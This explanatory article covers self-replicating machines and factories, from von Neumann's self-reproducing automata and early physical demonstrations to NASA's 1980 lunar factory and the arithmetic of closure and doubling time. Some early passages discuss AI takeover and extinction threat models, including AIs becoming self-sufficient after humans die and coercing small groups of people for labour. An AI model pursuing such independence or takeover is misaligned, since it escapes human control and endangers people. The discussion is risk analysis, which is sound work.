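# Could machines multiply without human help? Self-replicating factories and nanotechnology

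## What it would mean for machines to multiply without people

A self-replicating machine is a machine, or system of machines, that makes a working copy of itself that can also copy itself. Bacteria do this routinely, but industrial machines have so far done it only with help from people, who dig ore, run plants, carry parts between machines and repair what breaks. Mathematicians have studied the logic of self-copying since the 1940s, and in 1980 a team working for NASA, the American space agency, sketched a factory for the Moon that would build more factories. Progress in artificial intelligence has revived interest in the subject, because AI systems that could direct robots might take over the work that industry still needs people to do.

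Software is the easy part to multiply, because a trained AI model is a file of numbers that a computer can duplicate in seconds or minutes. But the copy does nothing until it runs on chips, which need a building, a power supply and eventually replacement. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, points out that AIs could at first fit more copies onto the same hardware by making their code more efficient or distilling themselves into smaller models. She expects those savings to run out. After that, more copies would require more mined quartz, silicon wafers, lithography machines to etch the wafers into chips, and power stations.

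### A system that reproduces, and no single parent

Machines could reproduce as a group without any one of them being able to build a copy of itself. A robot contains motors, bearings and chips that come from very different plants, and no single robot needs to be able to make them all. The novelist Samuel Butler made this point in 1872 in *The Machines*, part of his satirical novel *Erewhon*. Its fictional author answers the objection that machines have no reproductive system. He grants that no steam engine was ever made entirely by one or two others of its own kind. Each part of the engine has its own "special breeders", machines that make only that part, and another department of industry assembles the parts. He argues that a complicated machine is "a city or society" and that we are wrong to treat it as a single thing.

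People organise all this breeding, but Butler's author still thinks the machines have a reproductive system. Red clover cannot reproduce unless the bumblebee pollinates it, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. People are part of the machines' system in the same way that the bee is part of the clover's. Jun, Si and colleagues (2017), in *Fundamental Principles in Bacterial Physiology*, credit Butler as probably the first to write about self-replicating machines that evolve. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018) stresses, in its reading of the novel, that he had in mind the collective reproduction of mixed groups of machines.

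On that view, industry already multiplies. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) quote an engineer's observation that all the factories in the United States, as a system, can plainly make more of their own kind, "or where else did they come from?" They argue that an economy that produces its own physical structure should be called self-replicating whether people or computers control it. That definition is defensible, but it leaves open whether the system would continue without people.

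### The plague test

Cotra built her definition around that question. *Self-sufficient AI* (January 2026) describes a set of AI systems together with the physical infrastructure that supports them: the chips, the industries that make and power the chips, and the robots that build and maintain those industries. The set is self-sufficient if the AIs could "keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" after every human dropped dead. By "indefinitely" she means until they reach hard physical limits. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, she asked whether the machines would still maintain themselves, keep the power on and grow in number if a plague killed everyone. Butler's author had considered the reverse case, writing that if every machine and all knowledge of mechanics were destroyed, humanity would be extinct in six weeks, apart from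 a few miserable stragglers.

The test applies to the world as it is on the day of the plague, so an AI system could fail it despite knowing how to run a power station through robots. If nobody had installed the robots and human crews still did the work, the AIs might struggle to build robots quickly enough to save the grid. Cotra regards this dependence on deployment as an advantage of the definition. She expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to automate within a couple of years of AI becoming able to do the work, so anyone who doubts that disagrees with her about the future, not just about the meaning of a word. She also concedes that there will probably be a period when robots do most of the work, a few people still do odd tasks, and nobody is sure how replaceable those people are.

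Cotra wants such a milestone because of the risk of human extinction. AIs that killed everyone before they could sustain themselves would also bring about their own end, so she treats self-sufficiency as a requirement for AI to cause full extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, lists four things an AI would need to exterminate humanity. One is the ability to keep operating without human support, since the killing would have to continue after society had started to collapse.

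Vermeer's condition is the weaker of the two because it requires the machines to last only until the last survivors are dead, while Cotra's requires them to last indefinitely. Cotra's condition applies only to AIs that aim to survive, since a system indifferent to its own future could manage with the shorter period. Neither condition applies to a loss of control that leaves people alive. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while still depending on people for important physical tasks, and she warns against waiting for self-sufficiency before putting safeguards in place.

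### Running, repairing, replacing, expanding

Running without people is different from multiplying without them, and much confusion about machine independence comes from treating the two as the same. A data centre with fuel and working equipment can run for a while with nobody present. How long it runs depends on its supplies and on luck with breakdowns, and is not evidence that it could make even one chip.

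To *repair* itself, the system needs robots that can find a fault, reach it and fit a spare part. It can then run longer, perhaps much longer, but only until the spare parts run out. The robots and the tools they use on one another also wear out.

To *replace* what wears out, the system must manufacture spare parts, which requires nearly all of industry: mines, smelters, chemical plants, chip factories, and the makers of the machines inside them. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) describes this problem in its plan for a lunar factory. However well automated it was, the factory would eventually exhaust the local ore, fall into disrepair or become obsolete, and construction workers would have to travel to the Moon to overhaul it. As a solution, the report proposes a factory that could build its own successors.

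*Expanding* takes the same abilities as replacing worn-out machines, but at a higher rate of production. An industrial complex with 1,000 tonnes of machinery, a tenth of which wears out each year, must make 100 tonnes of new machinery a year, of the right kinds, to stay the same size. If it makes only 60 tonnes, it shrinks, however capable its robots are, and if it makes 170 tonnes, it grows by 7 per cent in a year.

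Cotra's test also requires the system to keep going "indefinitely". A complex that copied itself ten times and then stopped because its mine was empty would be a self-replicating machine, but it would fail her test. A growing system uses up its best ores and easiest power sources and has to find others. It may also heat or pollute its surroundings, and it may need protection against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. She infers that self-sufficient AIs would have to advance science and technology well beyond what people know today.

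### How many people the machines still need

Machines' dependence on people is a matter of degree. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. She would like someone to map the whole chain of production and track that number as it falls towards a million, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. The lower numbers matter a great deal to anyone worried about a hostile AI, because once machines need only a few thousand or a few hundred people, a small group acting willingly or under threat could supply all the human labour required.

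The workers' skill matters as well as their number. Experienced semiconductor technicians are scarce and hard to replace. Cotra suggests a weaker milestone at which the people need no special skill. They wear cameras and earpieces, and an AI with all the knowledge tells them what to do with their hands. Lee agrees that this could in theory become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything a person can at a reasonable cost, but he doubts people would put up with it.

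But Lee disputes that the number could fall to thousands. Even if robots do 99 per cent of the work at every site, he argues, someone has to be present for the remaining 1 per cent, and the sites are scattered across the world. If industry needs a mineral from a mine in Chile, there must be a person at that mine. The mines, logging camps, telephone poles and crawl spaces full of cable would together require far more than a few thousand people, though Lee does not know whether the total is millions or hundreds of millions. He also rejects Cotra's picture of millions of bodies at work, only thousands of them human. His objection is strong against an industry laid out like today's, but weaker against one that AI planners had redesigned to use fewer sites and fewer materials, if such a redesign is possible.

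In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra measures an industry's dependence on people by how much output it would lose if they vanished, rather than by counting them. In every major sector today, she says, the loss would be 100 per cent. Without farmers, for example, combine harvesters would stand still in the field. She calls the first point at which the loss drops below 100 per cent *adequacy*. At *parity*, removing the AIs would reduce output more than removing the people. At *supremacy*, removing the people would raise output, as it already does in chess, where a human partner only hinders the computer.

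Adequacy is a low bar, because any output without people meets it. If the complex in the example above could make 60 tonnes of machinery a year with nobody there, it would be adequate but would still dwindle away. Cotra places supremacy in producing chips, power and the rest of what AI runs on well beyond bare self-sufficiency.

### Closure and doubling time

Engineers use the term *closure* for how fully a system can make everything it needs to copy itself. A system with full closure needs nothing from outside except the raw materials and energy it gathers for itself. Freitas and Merkle divide the requirement into matter, energy and information. The system must be able to shape every material it consists of, generate enough power in the right forms, and direct all the work. A factory that makes all its own parts but relies on human supervisors falls short on information. For the plague test,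 the physical work and knowledge that people supply therefore count as imports, along with any parts the factory cannot make.

*Doubling time* is how long a population of machines, or an economy's output, takes to double. At 7 per cent growth a year, the 1,000-tonne complex doubles in about ten years. Suppose it has 96 per cent closure by weight, so that each new complex of the same size needs 40 tonnes of imported parts. This cuts imports by a factor of 25 compared with shipping in everything, but the need for imports still grows as fast as the machines do. Ten doublings turn one complex into 1,024, and the 1,023 new ones will have taken in almost 41,000 tonnes of imported parts, not counting replacements. Without full closure, growth depends on the supplier, and if the supplier disappears at any stage, expansion stops once the stock of imported parts runs out.

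The doubling time also determines whether anyone needs to care soon. Those ten doublings take a century at one per decade, but only ten years at one per year. Jun and colleagues, who study living cells, treat a bacterium as a factory that builds another factory. They identify two quantities that govern its doubling time: the duration of the longest chain of steps that must happen in sequence, and how much successive generations overlap. The doubling time equals the duration of that chain if each new factory starts copying itself as soon as it is complete, and is shorter if finished sections can start work on the next generation before then.

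Economists have taken up the question for this reason. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find that fully automating production, "so that machines can self-replicate", would dramatically raise the growth rate. In an ordinary economy, a firm that buys more machines soon needs more workers to run them. *The AI Industrial Explosion* starts from the premise that, once machines do the work, growth is limited by how fast the economy's physical capital can reproduce itself. *The Industrial Explosion* measures this speed by the time it takes the number of robots to double. The argument doesn't assume human extinction, only that producing more no longer takes more human labour. People could still be around as owners and customers.

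### Two routes

Cotra sees two very different paths to self-sufficient AI. In one, robots spread through existing mines, factories and power stations until no job there needs a person. Every part of this supply chain already works with human workers, so the difficulty is in replacing them and getting the machines to make the remaining things they can't yet make.

The other branch relies on machines of microscopic or molecular size. Its best-known form is the molecular assembler, a proposed machine that would build objects, possibly including copies of itself, by placing atoms or small molecules. Cotra also imagines a route closer to biology, in which highly intelligent AIs in a data centre direct people and robots in laboratory research that yields tiny, partly biological machines that replicate by themselves. In her January essay she speculated that AI might eventually run inside machines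 resembling bacteria, which copy themselves within hours out of abundant elements such as carbon and oxygen. Such machines would not need today's long supply chains, but someone would first have to invent them. Cotra does not think it is safe to assign this branch a very low probability. Lee accepts that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some way to do without people, but thinks this may require a new kind of technology that takes decades to develop.

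## How a machine can build a copy of itself

Both routes require machines to make other machines as complicated as themselves. Animals and plants produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and simple organisms have over time given rise to much more complicated ones, but there is an old reason to doubt that machines can do the same. A machine that builds another seems to need a complete plan of the product as well as the equipment to carry out the plan. It should therefore always be more complicated than its product, as a machine tool is more complicated than the parts people make with it, and each generation would be simpler than the last.

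The Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann described this paradox in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, which Arthur Burks later edited for von Neumann's *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). Von Neumann remarked that either of the two contradictory conclusions can seem obvious within a minute. He tried to settle the matter by working out how a machine could copy itself.

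### A machine among loose parts

Von Neumann imagined a machine floating in a container with a practically unlimited supply of parts. It would catch parts as they bumped into it, identify them and join them together. In 1948 he described eight kinds of part to a small group of friends at the Institute for Advanced Study. Four kinds produced signals or combined them by simple logical rules, such as passing a signal on only when two inputs were active together. Girders made up the frame, and "muscles" contracted when a signal reached them, pulling other parts into place. The last two kinds welded parts together and cut them apart. The machine could identify a part by testing it, since a girder, for instance, carries no signal and a muscle contracts.

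Von Neumann considered a machine that would examine an object, list its parts and their connections, and build a duplicate from the list. The object could even be the machine itself. But this method has to produce a description before it can build anything, so he thought it simpler to start with the description. The parts of a finished machine also connect in all directions, which makes it hard to keep track of the ones already listed. A description can be a single chain, which is easy to follow from end to end. Von Neumann's description was a row of girders that worked like a punched tape, with a side piece at a joint standing for 1 and a bare joint for 0. The machine could therefore make a tape from the same loose parts it used for everything else.

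Copying by inspection is harder but possible. *More Recent Developments*, a chapter in a history of self-replicating machines, credits Richard Laing with demonstrating it in a simple mathematical model in the 1970s.

### Constructor, copier and controller

Von Neumann's design has three components and a description. *Constructor A* takes the description of any machine and builds that machine from the loose parts, consuming the description in the process. *Copier B* consumes any description and produces two copies of it. *Controller C* switches A and B on in the right order and separates the product from its parent. Writing φ(X) for the description of a machine X, suppose someone attaches φ(X) to the combined machine A + B + C:

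1. C switches on B, which turns φ(X) into two identical copies.
2. C switches on A, which builds X from one of the copies and consumes it.
3. C ties X to the remaining copy and cuts the pair loose.

The product is X together with its own description. Since X can be any machine, it can be A + B + C, and the whole process becomes

(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) → (A + B + C), and (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

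The offspring has everything its parent started with, so it can reproduce too. The parent, however, has used up its description and cannot reproduce again. The remedy, given in Burks's notes to the lectures, is for B to make three copies so that the parent can keep one. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university course notes, presents the scheme in this form. With two copies, only one machine can reproduce at any time, whereas with three, the number of machines that can reproduce doubles every generation for as long as the parts last.

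C helps to build a machine that includes C, but von Neumann argued that this is not circular, because he had defined all three components to work with any X before he chose a particular one. Only the description, which comes later, refers to the components. He also pointed out that none of the three can reproduce alone. A can only turn a description into an object, B can only copy descriptions, and C mainly switches the other two on and off.

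### One description, two uses

The offspring needs a description to reproduce, so the parent has to supply one. Suppose the constructor built the description as it builds the rest of the offspring, by following instructions. The description would then have to include a description of itself, which would have to include a description of that description, and so on without end, so it could not fit on a finite tape.

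Von Neumann's tape avoids this because it describes only the machine. A follows the tape as instructions, while B copies it piece by piece without interpreting it. *From Idea to Reality*, an earlier chapter of the same history, identifies this double use as the fundamental feature of the design. A workshop with a manual for building workshops could do the same. The staff follow the manual to build a second workshop, then photocopy the manual and leave the copy in the new building. The manual must explain how to build the photocopier, but it doesn't need a chapter on how to write the manual. Living cells also use their genes in both ways, following them to make proteins and copying them for the next generation.

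This also explains what was wrong with the original worry about complexity. The constructor does not have to be more complicated than its product, because the details of the product are on the tape and the same constructor can follow a longer tape. If the tape describes A + B + C plus some further machine D, the offspring will include D even though the parent did not:

(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C + D) → (A + B + C + D) + φ(A + B + C + D)

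D can be any machine, so a self-copying factory could make useful goods as well as more factories. The parent's tape must already contain the design of D. In engineering, a designer would put it there, but von Neumann also considered random changes to the tape. A change to the part that describes A, B or C usually makes the offspring sterile. If the change is to the part that describes D, the machine still reproduces and its descendants inherit the change. Von Neumann thought that defining self-reproduction to include such inheritable changes would exclude growing crystals, which reproduce in a naive sense but which nobody wants to count as self-reproducing.

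Von Neumann concluded that a machine with fewer than some minimum number of parts can build only things simpler than itself, while a machine above that minimum can build things as complicated as itself or more so. He had no good estimate of the minimum, but he thought it would be in the millions for a machine made from a dozen or two kinds of simple part. The minimum is lower if the parts are more complex. The British geneticist Lionel Penrose, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, complained that the body of the machine would need at least 32,000 parts. Those parts would probably have included manufactured devices such as vacuum tubes, motors and batteries.

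### What the argument proves and what it assumes

The scheme removes the logical objection to self-copying machines, but it is not a blueprint. Freitas and Merkle report that von Neumann described the version with floating parts only very informally. He put most of his effort into a mathematical version, in which the machine is a pattern on an endless grid of squares. Each square is in one of 29 states and changes according to its own state and those of its four neighbours. He left this work unfinished when he died in 1957, and others completed it.

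A contemporary estimate put the machine and its tape at about 200,000 squares, far too many for the computers of the 1950s. *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* (Pesavento, 1995) presented the first working implementation, with some simplifications. It also cites work by Christopher Langton showing that a pattern can reproduce without being able to build everything else, so von Neumann's all-purpose constructor is sufficient but not necessary for self-copying.

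Designs on paper or on a grid assume that the parts already exist. Von Neumann said that by taking the parts for granted, "one has thrown half of the problem out the window", and perhaps the more important half. He also saw that the wrong choice of parts could make the result worthless. If each part is as capable as a whole organism, there is nothing left to explain, and if the parts are single atoms, the designer gets lost in chemistry before reaching any question about organisation. He chose parts of intermediate complexity and admitted that only common sense could justify the choice. He had already conceded in his 1948 lecture, *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, that building on assumed parts is a poor way to check the assumptions.

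He also meant to ignore fuel in his first design and perhaps add a battery later as one more kind of part. The design cannot repair itself either, and *From Idea to Reality* notes that almost any damage from outside could stop it.

Even an undamaged machine would have to work very reliably. Von Neumann calculated how reliable the parts would have to be in a computer with 5,000 vacuum tubes, each switching 100,000 times a second, if a single error anywhere would stop it. For the computer to run for seven hours on average, each tube could make no more than about one error in 10 trillion operations, and he said that real tubes were worse than that. His computers stopped at the first fault and needed an engineer to fix it. A population of machines without people would have no engineer, so it would have to work around its faults, as organisms do to survive.

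### Blocks, railway cars and cubes

In the years after von Neumann's lectures, several people set out to build something that reproduced, using specially designed parts to make the task easier. Lionel Penrose began with two kinds of block, A and B, which Freitas and Merkle say he cut from plywood or vulcanite, a hard rubber. The blocks stood in a channel where they could slide but not pass one another. When Penrose shook the channel, loose blocks collided without joining. If he first put in a linked pair, its shape tilted the blocks that ran into it so that they hooked together too. The new pairs always matched the original, whether it was AB or BA.

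Penrose's pairs of blocks copied themselves with no computer, motor or tape. He supplied the blocks, the channel, the seed and the shaking, and each new pair inherited only the order of its blocks, AB or BA. He later built more elaborate pieces that formed longer chains and copied them in a way inspired by DNA. He argued that variation and natural selection could in principle act on such chains. He wanted to show how simple the first reproducing things on Earth might have been, and the blocks support that idea better than they support any claim about industry.

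In 1958 Homer Jacobson, a chemist at Brooklyn College, used a model railway to demonstrate self-replication. Two kinds of self-propelled car circulated on an oval track with sidings. One kind carried instructions in a mechanism inspired by punched cards, and the other could detect passing cars and switch the points. A coupled pair on one siding waited for the right cars to come round and diverted them onto the next siding, where they formed another pair. As *From Idea to Reality* explains, the instructions did not pass from parent to offspring, because every car of the first kind already had them when Jacobson put it on the track. He described a version that would copy the card but did not build it. He acknowledged as a weakness that such models are "simple assemblies of complex parts", whereas living things are complex assemblies of simple parts.

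In 2005, Hod Lipson's group at Cornell University demonstrated a robot that could assemble a working copy of itself from cubes. Each cube had its own motor, electronics and magnets, and could swivel about a diagonal cut through its middle. A small tower of cubes bent over, picked up more cubes and stacked them into a second tower, which helped to complete itself. The robot did not make any of the cubes. People had to keep placing new ones where the tower could reach them, and the table supplied the power.

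### A printer that makes parts

In 2005, the British engineer Adrian Bowyer started RepRap, a project to develop a 3D printer that could print many of its own parts. The printer builds objects by laying down melted plastic. Its designers said it could make about half of its parts, not counting nuts, bolts and other fasteners. A person still had to buy the motors, electronics and metal rods, feed in the plastic and assemble the new printer.

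The Cornell robot could assemble a copy of itself only from parts it could not make, while RepRap could make some of its parts but not put them together. A machine with both abilities would still need motors and electronics that had to be bought. RepRap's printed half consists mainly of brackets and similar plastic pieces, which are the easiest to make. Because a count of parts gives a bracket the same weight as a circuit board, "half" overstates how close the machine is to independence. *More Recent Developments*, which surveys work up to about 2020, reports that 3D printing could not yet produce a complete robot unassisted, with all the materials needed for its electronics, motors and power source.

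### Robots that absorb other robots

More recent work aims to build robots that grow and repair themselves. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) describes robots built from bars called Truss Links. Each bar weighs 280 grams, carries its own battery and can extend from 28 to 43 centimetres. Magnets at both ends let it attach to other bars at a wide range of angles. On its own, a bar can only crawl forwards and backwards.

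The main experiment began with six separate bars. Three joined to form a triangle, and the other three formed a star. The triangle then absorbed the star to form a flat diamond with a tail. The diamond crawled off a ledge and folded itself against an obstacle into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with a triangular base. The tetrahedron picked up a seventh bar from the ground and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two thirds faster on a gentle slope. In other trials, a robot dropped a dead bar and picked up a replacement, and a complete robot helped a flat arrangement of bars form a tetrahedron.

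That last trial comes closest to reproduction, but the work mostly demonstrates growth and repair rather than copying. Wyder and colleagues set a strict rule for robot metabolism: a robot may take in energy and robot parts, and only robots made of the same components may help it. Their hardware met the rule for physical help, but a person controlled the bars from a keyboard in every physical experiment, sometimes by starting pre-programmed movements. The researchers also used simulation to find a ledge and an obstacle that would make the folding work. People therefore supplied most of the information the bars needed, and they also manufactured the bars. The robots' size is limited too, because as a robot adds bars, its weight grows faster than the strength of its magnetic joints.

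### A design without electronics

All of these modular robots contain electronics that somebody else must make. In *Mechanical Self-replication*, Lano (2024) describes a design for a replicator without electronics, which he has tested in computer simulations but not built. It uses small cubic blocks of equal size that float in something like a fluid. Some are plain building material, and others serve as temporary filler and then dissolve. Blocks called movers expand at fixed times and push their neighbours, gluers join the blocks that pass in front of them, and sorters have ridges that test the grooves on other blocks.

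The tape in this design is a chain of blocks with a pattern of bumps. To copy it, one machine presses short sticks of blocks against the bumps and glues them into a new tape. To build a machine, Sorters first separate the incoming blocks by type. Recyclers then load each type onto a carrier whose shape matches one code on the tape, and a Decoder tries the carriers against the tape until one fits. The Decoder pushes the block off that carrier, so the blocks come out in the order encoded on the tape. Finally, a Builder glues the blocks into rows, the rows into sheets and the sheets into a solid object.

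Lano counts movers and gluers with different directions or timings as separate types of block. If eight types were enough, the system would need seven Sorters, eight Recyclers and one each of four other machines. At about 120 blocks per machine, these 19 machines would take 2,280 blocks. But he says that getting below 16 types would take "some imaginative tricks", and 16 types would need about 35 machines by the same count. Most of the material in each new copy would go into the tape that describes it. Lano puts the tape at 72,960 blocks, although his assumption of eight tape blocks per code gives only 18,240 if each machine block needs one code.

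Lano concludes that self-replication is "within the reach of current technology", but his simulations don't show this, because they assume a world without gravity or viscosity, where glued blocks never come apart and nothing rotates. He only sketches the Recyclers and hasn't worked out how the Builder would release what it has made. He also names jamming as one of the biggest problems, since one stuck machine can stop all the others. The design is valuable because it breaks von Neumann's A and B into simple mechanical steps, but it doesn't show that anyone could manufacture the blocks.

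### How much of the work is in the parts

These systems differ greatly in the complexity of the parts that people had to supply. Jacobson's cars, the Cornell cubes and the Truss Links used the most complex parts, since each part was already a small machine and only had to be joined to others. RepRap comes next, because it made its own plastic pieces but needed motors and circuit boards from elsewhere. Lano's blocks are simpler, each with a single function, but they exist only in simulation. Penrose's blocks are the simplest that anyone built, but they copied only a pair of hooked blocks, which could do nothing except make more pairs. None of these systems used simple parts to build a copy of a machine that could do useful work.

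Researchers have tried to close that gap. In 2017, Will Langford and colleagues proposed a set of just thirteen basic parts for building replicators, covering structure, flexible joints, electronics and movement. The German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse had earlier hoped to do something similar with standardised parts. In 1967 he introduced the word *Rahmen*, or frame, for everything that a replicator's surroundings must provide, including energy, raw materials, tools, prefabricated parts and information. A replicator that needs a simpler frame is more independent. According to *More Recent Developments*, Zuse began building an automatic assembly machine as a first step but abandoned it in 1974, apparently before it worked.

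Copying from finished modules is much easier than copying from ore, because most of the work, such as mining and refining metals, winding motors and making chips, is done before the copying starts. In 1956, the mathematician Edward F. Moore proposed machines that would reproduce from air, water, soil and sunlight instead of parts from a stockroom. He thought von Neumann had already solved the logic, and expected the chemical engineering to be the hardest part.

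## Self-replicating factories and the parts they cannot make

A designer can make self-replication trivial by choosing the right parts. In the summer of 1980, a team working for NASA at the University of Santa Clara considered a robot that would reproduce by fitting a fuse into a second robot that was complete except for that fuse. The team's actual task was much harder. It had ten weeks to sketch a factory on the Moon that would build another factory from soil and sunlight. Richard Laing, who had worked on copying by inspection, led the group.

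The team studied two designs. Georg von Tiesenhausen and Wesley Darbro had proposed a factory that builds complete, separate copies of itself. Each factory builds three copies and then switches to making useful goods, so three generations give a network of 40. Robert Freitas had proposed a single factory that grows outward from a small seed and can also build new seeds to send elsewhere. The designs grew more alike as the work went on, because both had to process materials, make parts and assemble them. The team worked out masses and power in detail only for Freitas's version.

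### A seed of 100 tonnes

The seed factory would weigh 100 tonnes, very roughly what four Apollo missions could have carried to the Moon. *Feasibility*, the engineering part of the NASA report, describes what would happen after it landed. Robots put up a temporary solar array and set out three radio beacons so that vehicles can find their position. Mining robots level the ground. Five paving robots then spend a year melting lunar soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs. Meanwhile, other robots unpack the rest of the factory, until it fills a disc 120 metres across.

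In normal operation, the mining robots dig a ring-shaped pit around the factory and carry the soil to a chemical plant. The plant sorts the minerals and treats them with hydrofluoric acid to recover metals and other elements. Casting machines and lasers turn these into parts, which robots store in a warehouse and later assemble. Mobile robots take the finished assemblies to wherever the factory needs a repair, or to its edge to add new machinery. A partly buried computer at the centre directs the work. A roof of solar cells, three or four metres above the floor, supplies the electricity and spreads outward as the factory grows.

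*Feasibility* gives these masses for a seed that can make 100 tonnes of its own components in a year:

| Part of the seed | Estimated mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Radio beacons | 1 |
| Paving robots | 12 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Chemical processing | 15.3–76.4 |
| Parts fabrication, without electronics | 0.1–20 |
| Assembly robots, warehouse, transport vehicles | 2.1–3.2 |
| Mobile assembly and repair robots | 4 |
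| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Solar roof | 22 |
| Total | 63.1–145.6 |
| Electronics plant | 3 |

The electronics plant is listed below the total because the other rows add up to the printed figure without it. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix on how the Lunar Manufacturing Facility (LMF) would make its parts, puts the same plant at 7 tonnes, citing a personal communication. The four-tonne difference hardly matters when the estimate for the chemical plant varies by 61 tonnes, but chips are the hardest thing the factory would have to make, and the team had only a rough guess at the equipment.

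Estimates of the factory's power needs range from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts, with a nominal figure of 1.7 megawatts. At 1.7 megawatts, the factory would use about 150 kilowatt-hours for each kilogram of new machinery. Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro's design might need gigawatts, so the power requirement was still very uncertain.

The team chose the 100 tonnes and the one-year replication time as trial values and checked whether its estimates were consistent with them. It chose 100 tonnes partly because some equipment does not shrink well. For example, the smallest practical acid plant weighs about a tonne, and the seed needs two. The team called its numbers "only crude estimates" and offered the design as a proof of principle.

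The year is also a *working* year, and the report's growth table counts each working year as two calendar years. A solar-powered factory on most of the Moon would be in darkness half the time, which probably explains the difference. In the simplest case, the factory spends the first working year setting up and then doubles every working year. After ten working years there are 512 seeds' worth of machinery, producing 51,200 tonnes a year. The team also worked out a faster case in which all the existing machinery helps to build the next unit. With N units at work, the next one takes 1/N of a year, so the time needed to reach N units is

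T = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

The factory then grows about 2.7-fold each working year instead of twofold, and after ten working years it has 12,367 units and makes more than 1.2 million tonnes a year. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who presented the design at a conference on space manufacturing, wrote that output could reach about a million tonnes a year "in just ten years". That is the faster case, which takes twenty calendar years according to the report's table and assumes that any number of factories can share one job without interfering with each other.

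### Three tests of closure

The team divided closure into three tests. A factory has *qualitative closure* if it can make every kind of part it contains, *quantitative closure* if it can make enough of each, and *throughput closure* if it can make them fast enough. Suppose the factory contains ball bearings. If it has no machine that can grind the balls, it fails the qualitative test. If the soil yields only half the chromium that the bearings need, it fails the quantitative test. If it needs three years to make the bearings for a copy that is due in one year, it fails the throughput test.

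Engineers would have to repeat these tests, because each remedy can create a new problem. A grinding machine fills the gap in bearings, but it has parts of its own, and some of those may need another machine. According to *Feasibility*, this process ends only if each kind of part requires, on average, fewer than one new kind. If a design starts with 1,000 kinds of part and each requires half a new kind, the list grows by 500, then 250, and so on, towards a total of 2,000. If each requires nine tenths of a new kind, the total approaches 10,000. At one or more, the list never stops growing. Nobody had measured this average for a real factory, and the team wrote that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy "remains unknown".

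To show rigorously that the seed could make every kind of part it contained, the team would have needed a list of every screw, spring and washer, and a way to make each one. It admitted that it had no such list, and thought that compiling and analysing one would take tens of thousands of working hours even for a simple system. Instead, it started from a general list of machine parts, such as bolts, gears, shafts, pipes and springs, and argued that four processes could make most of them: casting in plaster moulds, depositing metal vapour as thin sheet, drawing molten basalt into insulating fibre, and cutting with lasers. By the team's count, industry at the time used about 300 processes.

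Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro argued more generally that because all existing machines contain a finite number of kinds of part, which take a finite number of operations to make, a finite set of machines must be able to make everything. This is true, but it puts no limit on the size of the set, which could be as large as all of present-day industry.

The factory's lasers, for example, need very accurate mirrors, which seem to require a still more accurate machine to make them. One adviser pointed out that a laser can cut finely enough to finish the mirrors for another laser, so the factory might not need that machine. The factory could also extract enough carbon dioxide, nitrogen and helium to fill the lasers. But the team conceded that it did not yet know whether the factory could make all the lasers' parts and assemble them.

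**Enough material.** The team did its most careful work here. For each element, it calculated how many kilograms of soil the factory must process per kilogram of new machinery:

R = O / (E × I)

O is the element's share of the machinery, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers, which the team took to be 93 per cent for every element. Iron makes up 13.2 per cent of the soil on the Moon's dark plains, so even if half the machinery is iron, about 4 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery will supply it. Copper is present at only 14.4 parts per million, so if it makes up just 1 per cent of the machinery, the factory has to process almost 750 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of machinery. Since the plant can extract all the elements from the same soil, the total is the amount needed for the element that requires the most soil.

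A factory that used 84 elements in the proportions of American industry would need 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery. The team's own design used only 18 elements and needed 45 kilograms. A 100-tonne copy would therefore take about 300,000 tonnes of soil in the first case and 4,500 in the second. In both cases, the factory could obtain more than 90 per cent of its material from no more than 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery. The last tenth requires so much more soil that, as Freitas and Zachary noted, it may be cheaper to import it. These percentages cover only chemical elements, so a factory could extract all the iron, chromium and carbon in a ball bearing and still be unable to make the bearing.

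The team's estimates suggested that the factory could make a full set of its own parts in about a year. Without a parts list, the team assumed that a typical part weighed 100 grams, which gave the seed about a million parts, and that there were roughly 1,000 kinds, with 1,000 of each. A casting robot that makes 100 parts at a time would then have to finish a batch every 52 minutes, which allows about 30 seconds to shape each mould. To make enough aluminium sheet, the factory would have to deposit 5.7 thousandths of a millimetre a minute, and commercial equipment could already deposit about 50 thousandths. If one part in ten needed further machining, a single computer-controlled machine tool of the period could do all of it in 0.94 years.

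The calculation works, but only if the casting robot runs for practically every hour of the year, which leaves little time for breakdowns. It also relies on the average time per part, so a few kinds of part that take days each could delay the whole copy. Only the missing list would have shown whether there are any.

### What imports do to growth

Let *c* be the closure, the fraction of a new factory's mass that the existing one can make. Each tonne of new factory needs 1 − *c* tonnes of imported parts, so a tonne of imports is enough to build 1/(1 − *c*) tonnes of factory. That is 10 tonnes at 90 per cent closure, 25 at 96 per cent and 100 at 99 per cent.

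These ratios are generous for a space agency that pays by the kilogram, but they also limit growth. Suppose a 100-tonne factory has 96 per cent closure and could double every year, but receives only 10 tonnes of parts a year. Each delivery supports 250 tonnes of new machinery. After ten years, the factory would have grown to at most 2,600 tonnes, however fast its robots work, compared with 102,400 tonnes if parts were unlimited. A fixed flow of imports turns exponential growth into linear growth, where the factory adds the same amount each year.

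Wear makes this worse. If a tenth of the machinery wears out every year and replacements need the same share of imported parts as new machinery, the factory stops growing at 2,500 tonnes, because replacements use up the whole delivery. Raising closure to 99 per cent raises this limit to 10,000 tonnes. To keep growing exponentially, the factory needs either full closure or a supplier that grows as fast as it does.

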